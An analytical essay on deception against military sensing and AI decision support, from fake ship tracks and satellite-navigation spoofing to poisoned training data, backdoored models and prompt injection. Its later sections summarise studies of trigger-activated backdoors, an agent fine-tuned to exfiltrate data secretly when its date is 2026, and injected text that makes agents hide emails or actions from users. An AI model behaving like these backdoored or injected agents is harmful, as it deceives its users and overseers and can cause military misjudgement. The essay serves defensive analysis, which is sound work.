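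In November 2026 an Iranian supertanker called the Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on ship-tracking sites and seemed to sail through the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. The ship may not exist, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). It had no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for life, and no recorded voyages before that weekend. Several other tracking services did not list it. Analysts suspected Tehran of trying to complicate the monitoring of the strait, but nobody has established who sent the signals. The timing was bad because President Trump had just said he was considering new attacks on Iran.

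Checking the ship register can expose an invented ship, but not a false track that uses a real ship's number. It also can't reveal that a real ship is misreporting its own position. The Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese research vessel of doing this near Taiwan, according to gCaptain's *Philippines Accuses Chinese Vessel of Spoofing Location in Northern Waters* (2026).

### The false warships

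Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst for the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found suspected false tracks for nearly 100 real warships. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes his method. He and his colleagues had earlier noticed groups of sailing boats far out in the Atlantic whose positions had supposedly reached antennas on shore, which usually have a range of about 60 miles at most. The boats were entries in simulated races, and somebody had fed their positions to a public tracking site.

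The Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter then drew attention to the warships. On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS data showed nine Swedish naval vessels apparently on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. At first Bergman couldn't tell the false positions from real broadcasts. But AIS messages contain much more technical information than a navigator's screen displays, and in it he found a pattern specific to the false positions. He then searched a global AIS database. Between 27 August 2020 and 15 July 2021, the same pattern appeared in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels and hardly any other ships.

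A shared pattern could have had an innocent cause, such as a faulty type of transponder, so Bergman compared the tracks with satellite images taken at the same time. He used optical images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites and radar images from Sentinel-1, which can be taken through cloud and reliably show ships longer than 50 metres. He could make the comparison for 15 vessels from seven countries, and in every case the images showed no such ship at the suspect track's position. When he checked the same vessels during periods of normal broadcasts, a ship was visible every time.

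One of the 15 was the American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen. A radar image from 18 September 2020 showed two trawlers, 35 and 27 metres long, near its supposed position, but not the 100-metre survey ship. Its false track entered the Baltic on 23 September. Four days later the real ship was off Virginia, which it could not have reached from the Baltic in that time. Another image showed that the tracks of six warships, a flotilla around the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth off Ireland, were false.

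Fifteen confirmations out of 15 are good but not conclusive evidence about the other 80 or so cases. Even if 18 per cent of the tracks with the pattern were genuine, a run of 15 confirmations would occur about one time in 20. Six of the 15 cases, the ships of the flotilla, came from a single image, so the 15 are not fully independent.

One unconfirmed track put the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad on 26 November 2020. The track was too brief for any satellite image to coincide with it. Bergman thought it very unlikely to be real, because it fit the pattern and because a real incursion would probably have provoked a Russian reaction and press coverage.

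The case of the British destroyer HMS Defender came closest to a real confrontation. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odessa and sailing to the naval base at Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Bateman reported in *HMS Defender* that a live webcam showed both ships still in Odessa, roughly 300 kilometres away. On 23 June Defender did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside the waters Russia claims. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. Defender was broadcasting its true position. Bergman points out that if it had been silent, a false track could easily have shown it closer to shore or making threatening manoeuvres.

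Nobody has established who made the tracks. Only stations on land recorded them, not satellites, which suggests that somebody inserted them into the data instead of broadcasting them at sea. But the tracks came in through several stations. A receiver in Gdynia, Poland, logged one position near Kiel, which is more than 300 miles away and far out of range, while nearby receivers logged other positions. Bergman could not work out how the positions got into the data.

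Some experts suspect Russia. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher, said in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *AIS Spoofing in Contested Waters* (2021) that the data fitted a pattern of Russian disinformation, though he couldn't be sure. Bergman told the BBC in *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* that all but two of the vessels belonged to NATO or NATO-allied countries, and that the tracks clearly focused on waters that Russia holds or occupies. The other two were Russian warships that appeared to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. A Russian forger might have added them as cover, but an outsider who wanted both sides to see incursions could have produced much the same mixture. It's impossible to tell from the tracks alone which explanation is right.

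Britain's defence ministry told the BBC that the false tracks of the carrier group had no operational impact, and Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, said warships would never use AIS in times of tension and war. A navy knows where its own ships are, and Russian coastal radar could presumably show that there was no destroyer off Kaliningrad. False tracks are more dangerous for a headquarters that watches a distant sea mainly through purchased data.

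### Checking who sent the message

Humphreys recommends adding a digital signature to each AIS message, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A forger could then no longer use a warship's identification number. But an AIS position report has only 168 bits of content, according to *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a study of spoofing detection, and a widely used compact signature takes 512. Signing every report would roughly quadruple the data on two radio channels that carry only 9,600 bits a second each. Ships could add less data by signing one report in several, but every ship would still need a key and equipment to use it.

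Abdul Razak and colleagues tried to recognise the sender without changing the messages. Small flaws in a transmitter's electronics distort its signal, and a forger can't remove them by editing the text. A neural network turns each burst of signal into a list of numbers, and the detector measures how far this list lies from stored examples of known ships. It converts the distance into p, the share of genuine bursts that lie even further away, and keeps a running score g:

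g(new) = max(0, g(old) + ln(0.095 / p))

An ordinary burst with p = 0.5 lowers the score by about 1.7, while a strange one with p = 0.001 raises it by about 4.6. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, about 37 in the main tests. It would therefore take nine of these strange bursts in a row to set off the alarm, and a moving ship sends nine bursts within a minute and a half.

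The team recorded ships in the Istanbul Strait over 13 days. At least ten days after training on the known ships, and with its threshold reset using fresh traffic from them, the detector caught 88.8 per cent of unknown transmitters and raised false alarms on 5.3 per cent of genuine traffic. With the original threshold, the false-alarm rate was 20.9 per cent. Even the lower rate is a problem when impostors are rare. If 1,000 genuine ships and one impostor passed through a strait, officers would have to investigate about 54 alarms, of which at most one would be correct.

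The detector also has to compare the signal with the claimed ship's own record. When one known ship used another's number, a detector that checked only whether the transmitter was familiar did no better than chance. With the claimed ship's record, it separated genuine ships from impostors almost perfectly. The researchers did not consider a forger who copies another transmitter's flaws. The method also needs the original radio signal, so it couldn't detect false positions that someone inserts directly into a database, as probably happened with the warships.

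### False satellite navigation

A ship with an honest crew and a genuine transponder can still report a false position if its satellite-navigation receiver is wrong. Signals from navigation satellites are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with counterfeits. The receiver then calculates a position chosen by the attacker, and the ship broadcasts it. Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming because everything still appears to work, whereas jamming leaves an obvious gap in the data.

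*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) looked for such spoofing in the AIS reports of more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Its software predicts where each ship will be next if it holds its speed and course. It flags a report that is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots or puts the ship on land. If at least 70 per cent of a ship's reports over half an hour are flagged, the software counts an episode. It then looks for areas where several ships had episodes together.

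The team found 31 such areas, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. One was in the Red Sea near Sudan, where the 75,000-ton container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after its navigation went wrong. The same spoofing pattern had been present there in January. The software raises few false alarms. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, it flagged a median of under 0.1 per cent of vessels.

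Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that the check also misses shifts of under 5 kilometres, episodes of under half an hour and interference with a single ship. These gaps are tolerable in a map of interference but serious for anyone trying to prevent a clash. HMS Defender went 1.8 nautical miles (about 3.3 kilometres) inside the disputed waters. A false shift of that size could make a passage outside the line look like an incursion, and the check would not detect it.

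The affected ships may not be the target of the interference. Raymaker and colleagues hypothesise that interference near Gaza spilled over from air defence. A commander who sees a rival's patrol boats appear to jump across a border may be seeing a side effect of a third country's drone defences.

A ship can check its satellite position against radar echoes from a known coastline, or against inertial sensors, which add up its movements from a known starting point. But inertial estimates drift, so a spoofer who shifts the false position slowly enough can stay within the expected error. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that a spoofer can't generate, but most of the merchant ships on a commander's screen don't have access to them.

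### Decoys and misleading patterns

A decoy only has to reproduce what the sensor measures. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes how Russia sends unarmed foam and wood drones towards Ukraine along with armed ones. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back to their source, so on radar it looks enough like an armed Shahed drone for defenders to treat it as one. According to media reports, decoys have made up half of the drones in these swarms. They cost under $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker.

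These decoys are meant to exhaust air defences. A third actor would more likely want to create a false picture, for example by placing dummy launchers where a rival's satellites will photograph them. Maurin, who worked in a command post at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, argues that deception should now target the automated chain of sensing and classification as well as the human commander. He says the effect on automated classifiers is proposed, not observed, and notes that a system trained on confirmed decoys will recognise them. He founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

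An adversarial pattern exploits the recognition model instead of the sensor. A model trained to find launchers scores each part of an image using fine details of texture and colour as well as the shapes a person would look for. Anyone who can run the same model, or a similar one, can search for the changes that affect the score most. The resulting pattern may look like coloured blotches to an analyst, yet hide a launcher from the software or cause the software to label an ordinary lorry as a launcher. A third party would probably put the pattern on a lorry, because a false threat is more likely to provoke a strike and another country's launcher would be hard to paint.

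A high success rate for such a pattern in a digital test shows that the model has a weakness, but it is poor evidence that anyone could exploit it in the field. In a digital test, researchers alter the pixels of a stored image, so the model receives exactly the pattern they computed. In a physical test, they print or paint the pattern and photograph it outdoors, where shadow, dirt, blur and the viewing angle all change it. Patterns are especially hard to preserve in overhead images. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide fills only about 400 pixels, and any detail in the pattern smaller than a pixel disappears. In Sentinel-2 images, which have 10-metre pixels, the launcher would be little more than a dot.

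The best defence against decoys and painted patterns is a second kind of sensor. Paint that fools a camera has little effect on radar, and a wooden launcher doesn't give off the heat of a running engine. A decoy maker can add a metal reflector and a heater, so a second sensor makes deception harder but not impossible. Training the model on known fakes also helps, but much less against new ones.

A person who sees the image will often notice a strange patch at once. Maven's analysts check the software's detections, so they should see a false launcher, but they may not see a real launcher that the software has missed. To find missed launchers, a headquarters has to have people examine a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing.

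### Forged calls, reports and pictures

Maurin's first mission, on 5 January 2025, was to make a fake radio call. His side didn't know who held a certain trench but knew that Russian forces were listening, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and checking the trench. The Russians were sensible to verify the call, but doing so revealed that they held the trench. A headquarters that checks a doubtful report by sending aircraft or switching on a radar can also give itself away, so it needs some checks that outsiders can't see.

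Maurin used only a radio and his own voice. With generative AI, a forger can produce many false reports, with matching pictures and recordings. A US special operations leader warned in August 2026 that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026).

The strongest protection for images from a force's own drones and satellites is to have the camera sign each one at capture. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that nobody has changed the pixels since. The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera pointed at a dummy launcher, or at a screen showing a forged picture, will still produce a validly signed image. Cropping or compressing an image changes its pixels and breaks the signature, unless the processing software adds a signed record of what it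 did. Most pictures on the public internet have no signature, so a missing one is hardly evidence of forgery.

An analyst with an unsigned satellite image can check it against one from another satellite, much as Bergman did. His check worked because he was studying past events and could wait. Sentinel-1 covers a given place in Europe only about every other day, and a mobile missile launcher can be somewhere else within an hour. Armed forces have access to more satellites than Bergman had, but a forger can time a fake for a cloudy night or a gap between passes.

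### How one false source becomes several

Command software combines reports from many sources, a process called data fusion, and normally assigns more confidence to a report when sources agree. But sources can agree because they copied the same false report. The simulated sailing races are a harmless example. Their made-up positions went into one public site, where they appeared among real ships, and such sites pass their data to other providers and to subscription services for marine monitoring.

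Suppose a false track of a destroyer enters in the same way. Two data companies take it from the site and sell it under their own names, a news outlet publishes a map based on one company's data, and an analyst's report cites the news outlet. A headquarters now has four documents that place the destroyer in a rival's waters. A language model asked to summarise them may write that four sources agree, and the next officer may read only the summary. If one report justifies multiplying the odds of a real incursion by four, software that treats all four as independent will multiply them by 256.

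Fusion can also attach a false identity to a real object. A coastal radar may detect a ship without identifying it. If a false AIS track for a destroyer passes close by, the software may merge the two and label the radar contact as the destroyer. The officer then sees a destroyer apparently confirmed by radar, although the radar detected only an unidentified ship.

To prevent this, the software should keep a verifiable record, called provenance, of which sensor produced each report and who has handled it since. It can then count original sensors instead of documents. Purchased data often lacks such a record, and even Bergman needed more information to link individual positions to the antennas that had supposedly received them. Counting sensors also fails against satellite-navigation spoofing. Thirty ships in a spoofed area send 30 separate reports, but one transmitter has made them all wrong.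 The software therefore has to account for the reports' shared dependence on the same satellite signals.

### Data as a military target

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting AI decision-support systems, so many armed forces now have both a reason to attack data and data of their own to protect. They also warn that the consequences for civilians who use data could be profound. A navy that broadcast false ships over AIS to confuse an enemy's software would also put them on the screens of merchant crews trying to avoid collisions.

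The law offers limited protection. Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers whether a state that poisons the data used to train a rival's AI breaks the international rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The answer depends mainly on what the attacker intends the corruption to achieve. Intent is hard to prove even when the attacker is known, and nobody has identified who was behind the false warships. If rivals routinely attacked each other's data, a third party could also hide its own attacks more easily.

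## Poisoned data, hidden backdoors and planted instructions

A false ship track misleads software that is working as intended. Outsiders can also change how the software behaves by tampering with what a model has learned or the material it retrieves, or by planting text that it follows as instructions. Most of these attacks do not require breaking into the system. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that it may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it.

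An attacker can introduce poisoned data, backdoors or planted instructions at four points. The first is training, when a developer trains the model on text and images, many of them from the public web. The second is delivery, when a supplier sends the finished model, and later its updates, as files. The third is document search, when the system looks through a store of documents to answer a question. The fourth is when an AI agent reads emails, web pages and reports while carrying out a task. A defence at one point does little to protect the others.

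### Two hundred and fifty documents

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model later behaves wrongly. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a phrase, is present. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes ordinary tests.

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models fairly safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers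 that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

The team planted a harmless behaviour in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the resulting text, which is how improbable it was. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were as vulnerable as the smallest, although they had read over 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training data.

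The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. The planted behaviour was more serious here, because the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. This probably matters more to armed forces than the gibberish result. Few of them train a large model from scratch, but many will fine-tune one on their own reports and images, and outside contractors often gather such data.

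Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, and an officer would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. They also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly notes that the study does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex scheme for stealing data.

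### From gibberish to commands

A follow-up in October 2026 settled one of these questions by showing that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then put the models through clean post-training and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger was present, the agent still issued a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing.

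The success rate depended heavily on the trigger. With one that occurs naturally in a user's own request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. That implies a success rate of at least 8 per cent for a single try, which is high enough to threaten an agent that works all day. With an artificial trigger that someone has to insert into the material, the 32-try figure was 10.5 per cent. Larger models were more vulnerable to the natural trigger, with the 32-try rate rising from 13.1 per cent for the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent. The poisoned models almost never issued the command on ordinary requests, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

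But this took far more poisoned text, since 0.1 per cent corresponds to about half a million short documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, the agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run with the artificial trigger. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents of the 2025 study. So the agent rarely issued the dangerous command after training on about as much poisoned text as had reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. The comparison is rough, since the models and measures differ, but it suggests that the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how much poisoned text a harmful backdoor needs.

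Both studies planted a fixed response. A third actor who wants a war would prefer something subtler, such as a tendency to overrate one country's hostility. Fine-tuning can already produce a similar bias. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes test models trained to write negatively about one named person whenever that person came up, with no special phrase needed. Most of the paper's models were trained on data in which 10 per cent of the examples were poisoned, so it is much better evidence of what a corrupt contractor could do than of what a stranger on the web could do.

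In its account of the 2025 study, Anthropic argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting the poisoned documents into the training data. That has become easier. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed that text planted in public discussion areas on other people's websites can end up in training data, and they developed a way to estimate how much of it remains after developers clean the data. The attacker does not choose who collects the text, so two rivals whose models learned from the same web pages could both end up with the same backdoor, which would suit someone who wanted to deceive both sides.

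### Knowing where the data came from

The main defence is provenance, as it is for sensor reports. The developer records where each item in the dataset came from, who labelled it and how it was processed, then signs the dataset so that any later change can be detected.

This works well for a few thousand military images with known photographers and labellers, but much less well for web text, where the record may show only that a page came from a certain site on a certain day. A signature is also valid on a dataset that was poisoned before signing, just as it is on a photograph of a dummy launcher.

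Developers can also filter the data, but a filter has to be almost perfect. One that catches 99 per cent of 25,000 poisoned documents lets 250 through. The poison that Hu and colleagues found most effective read like ordinary technical prose, so a filter had little to detect. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* describes an attack that got past even unrealistically strong dataset screening and worked across model families.

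Anthropic nevertheless thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. That is true for a developer who has both. A ministry of defence that buys a finished model usually has only the model, and if it rents access through a supplier's servers, it may not have even that.

### The model as delivered

Someone could alter a model on its way from the supplier, or the model could already be bad when it leaves. Signed model files address the first risk. If the headquarters checks the supplier's signature before loading the file, it will detect a change to even one parameter among billions. Every update must be signed and checked the same way, because an update can replace a sound model with a corrupt one.

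A signature doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier signed it, whether it came from poisoned data, a dishonest employee or a break-in at the supplier. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list such "sleeper agents" among the ways military decision-support systems could fail. Their example is a model that behaves normally in testing but then targets allied forces. They also doubt that the commercial models inside these systems have been tested enough. Anyone can also alter an open-weight model and publish the result with a valid signature of their own.

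*SilentCall* (2026) shows why checking a model's answers isn't enough. It describes an open-weight agent fine-tuned so that, when the system's date fell in 2026, it made a hidden request to another program and sent data out. The user saw the same answer either way, and an acceptance test with the clock set to 2025 would have found nothing wrong. The paper's defence therefore inspects the agent's requests to other programs. It would not catch a backdoor that only slants a paragraph in a briefing, because that involves no suspicious request.

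A buyer who has the model file can also search it for backdoors. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how well such searches work. The searcher had the model's parameters and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Methods that gradually adjust an input until the model misbehaves never recovered the backdoor's trigger, and instead found general ways to break the model's restraints.

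A much cruder method did better. It tried about 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. Someone checking a real model would have to guess it, and the number of possible guesses grows quickly with the trigger's length, since the same 24,000 tokens make 576 million pairs. Where the trigger is a subject, such as a person or a country, there may be no phrase to find.

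No method reliably found every backdoor. But Hughes and colleagues observed that poisoning made models easier to jailbreak in general. A buyer who finds a model unusually easy to jailbreak therefore has reason to suspect tampering, even without finding the trigger.

### One false notice

Military systems need newer information than any training run can supply. When an officer asks a question, the software searches a document store and gives the model the best-matching passages along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can add a document to the store can influence the answers the same day, without tampering with the model's training or using a backdoor trigger.

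Many agents also keep a memory, a file of notes they write for themselves and reread in later sessions. An agent can copy a false statement from the store into its memory, where it can remain after somebody has corrected the original.

Suppose a relief operation uses a harbour, and somebody posts a false notice on a local shipping site that the north pier is closed until spring. Headquarters automatically collects the site's content. When a logistics officer asks where ships can unload, the search returns the notice because it matches the question. The model summarises it as "the north pier is unavailable until spring" and leaves out that the only source was an unsigned notice. The agent then saves this sentence in its memory as a fact about the harbour.

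On Wednesday a port official denies the closure, and a clerk deletes the notice from the document store. On Friday another officer asks for a briefing on how fast supplies can arrive. The agent's memory still lists one pier instead of two, so the briefing gives half the true rate. The officer never saw the notice and has no reason to doubt the figure. If the officer asks the agent to confirm it, the agent may read the same note again. Nobody broke into any system, and the notice contained no instructions.

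The remedy is to record the source and date of each memory entry, and the person or program that wrote it. When the clerk deletes the notice, software can then find and remove the entries that depend on it, and list the briefings that used them. Entries can also expire, so that a statement about a pier lapses after a week unless a fresh source supports it. Limiting who can write to the store also helps, but intelligence staffs need material from outside sources they don't control.

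These measures have gaps. If a summary blends ten sources and one is false, deleting the summary also discards the information from the nine good ones, while keeping it preserves the error. An auditor reading the memory will spot a strange command but probably not a plausible false sentence about a pier. Wiping the memory at regular intervals is the surest method, but it also erases the stored information that made the agent useful, and it can't withdraw a briefing that somebody has already printed and acted on.

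Checking a model's answer against outside knowledge may not help either. Hershkovitz warns that analysts and models increasingly draw on the same sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific collections, and so may both reason "from the same corrupted base". The memorandum gives the example of the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that placed manipulated material in several language editions of Wikipedia. Models may learn this material in training or look it up later, and an analyst who checks their answers against Wikipedia could find the same falsehoods there.

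### Text that becomes an order

The false harbour notice could also have included a sentence instructing the agent to leave a certain ship out of every report. This is called prompt injection, where someone places text in material a language model reads and the model follows it as an instruction.

Language models are vulnerable to planted instructions because they receive the developer's rules, the officer's question and the retrieved notice as one sequence of tokens, and the same network processes them all. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give the rules more weight than the notice, but this is a learned tendency that unusual wording can defeat. Language models lack the separate channels that database software can use for commands and data, which ensure that a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever it contains.

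Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't be enough either, because military documents are full of instructions, and an officer may well want the agent to read an operations order and prepare what it requires. Whether the agent should act on an instruction depends on who wrote it and with what authority, and the agent can't verify that from the text alone.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 such attacks on 13 models from several companies. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent, including at least some against every model. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. In one, the agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read and left it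 out of its summary. In a command system, a similar attack could keep a warning out of a briefing. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so an outsider without that information would probably succeed less often.

Most newer figures come from the developers' own tests. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covered the company's results for a later model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gave OpenAI's figures from October.

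| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models | Public competition, per attempt | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
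| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of instructions in outside material | About 2.9% | Cross |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show how much the task and the number of attempts matter. Attacks on the same model all failed in a coding test, but most succeeded when it operated a screen and the attacker could keep trying. The added safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter. Models have since become more resistant. On Gray Swan's test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent for Opus 5.

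A measured attack success rate of zero deserves more caution than it usually gets. With 129 scenarios, a true success rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce no successes about one time in 20, and the result covers only the attacks the test's designers thought to include. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's coding agent and found a success rate of 0.00 per cent. An independent researcher then designed a targeted attack that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of tries. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, and describes an automated attacker the company trained to find new weaknesses.

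Even a low success rate can be dangerous when an attacker can try many times. If an outsider can place 100 documents where an agent will read them, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because every attack seems to fail on some tasks, but a headquarters that takes in thousands of outside documents a day gives an attacker many chances.

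### Keeping outside text away from the controls

Training reduces prompt injection but doesn't end it, so engineers also put barriers around the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes several that Microsoft uses. One, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions, but it still depends on the model to heed the mark. Another, FIDES, uses information-flow control, in which ordinary software outside the model tracks where each piece of text came from and blocks actions that untrusted text has influenced. That rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so an attacker can't get around it with clever wording.

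A related design splits the work between two components. The first reads the outside text but cannot act. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as a ship's name, a date and a position, and ordinary software checks that each field contains only what it should. The second component can act within its permissions but sees only the form. A sentence in the outside text telling the agent to hide a ship would not fit any field, so it would not reach the second component.

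Separation stops the system from treating outside text as orders, but it doesn't make the text true. The form can still contain a false position, and separation would have changed nothing in the harbour example. It also works poorly for jobs that need prose, such as a briefing on a rival's intentions, because a free-text summary can carry an instruction across the barrier. Strict tracking labels nearly everything in a command system untrusted, because nearly all intelligence comes from outside. If the software then asks an officer to approve every step, the officer will soon approve steps without looking.

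### Poisoning as a weapon of state

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025) that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of rivals' military AI before any war begins. A rival's drones might then fail to recognise American vehicles, and its commanders might stop trusting their software and go back to slower human decisions. Conti thinks poisoning data costs much less than defending against it. He accepts that rivals could do the same to the United States, which he considers particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

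Samuel White, a legal scholar in Singapore, writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that armed forces and civilians share and reuse datasets, so poisoned data meant for a targeting system can end up in systems used by hospitals or aid agencies. Once a model has learned from the data, the poison may be impossible to remove. The law of armed conflict would restrain some of this, but it applies only once a conflict exists, and the poisoning happens years earlier.

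A more basic objection is that poisoning a rival's software could start a war by accident. Conti counts a higher risk of "operational miscalculation" among the benefits. An enemy's miscalculation may help during a war, but in a peacetime crisis the rival's software could mistake an exercise for an attack, and the missiles would then fly towards the country that did the poisoning. Conti proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. The very low misfire rates reported by Hu and colleagues show that laboratory backdoors can be that precise, but those researchers could test their own models thousands of times, while a covert poisoner can't test the rival's.

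## Break-ins, jamming and loss of the system

Poisoned data and planted text can corrupt a command system without a break-in. An outsider who breaks in can read or alter the system's contents, and one who jams or destroys part of it can stop people from using it. Security engineers call these losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each affects a commander's decision differently.

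Suppose a division plans to send bridging vehicles to a river near a disputed border for an exercise. An intruder could read the plan without changing anything the division's commander sees, then send the rival the movement order without the page that calls it an exercise. Because the order is genuine, the rival's satellite images would match it when the vehicles move. The rival could then mistake the exercise for a real operation.

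If the intruder alters the records to show the rival's tanks gathering on the far bank, the commander may quickly and confidently make the wrong decision. This is worse than a false report from outside, because the staff use their own records to check outside reports. If the network goes down, the commander has to decide late or with outdated information, and guess why the network failed.

A patient intruder could combine all of these. After a month of reading, the intruder would know which reports the staff trust, and could then alter one and cut the link the staff would use to check it.

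### The Army's prototype and the memo

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one body of shared data. *Army Modernization* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes its four layers: the radios and satellite links, the computers, a common data layer, and the applications that soldiers use. In 2025 the defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller firms. Anduril said that eight weeks later it had a version working in a field test.

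In an internal memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, called for the Army to treat it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), he wrote that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli warned that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access".

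The missing logs were probably the worst fault. One stolen password exposes everything when access isn't limited, and without logs the staff can't work out afterwards what the thief read or changed, or which records to distrust. The flaw counts are weaker evidence, because code scanners report many flaws that no attacker could use.

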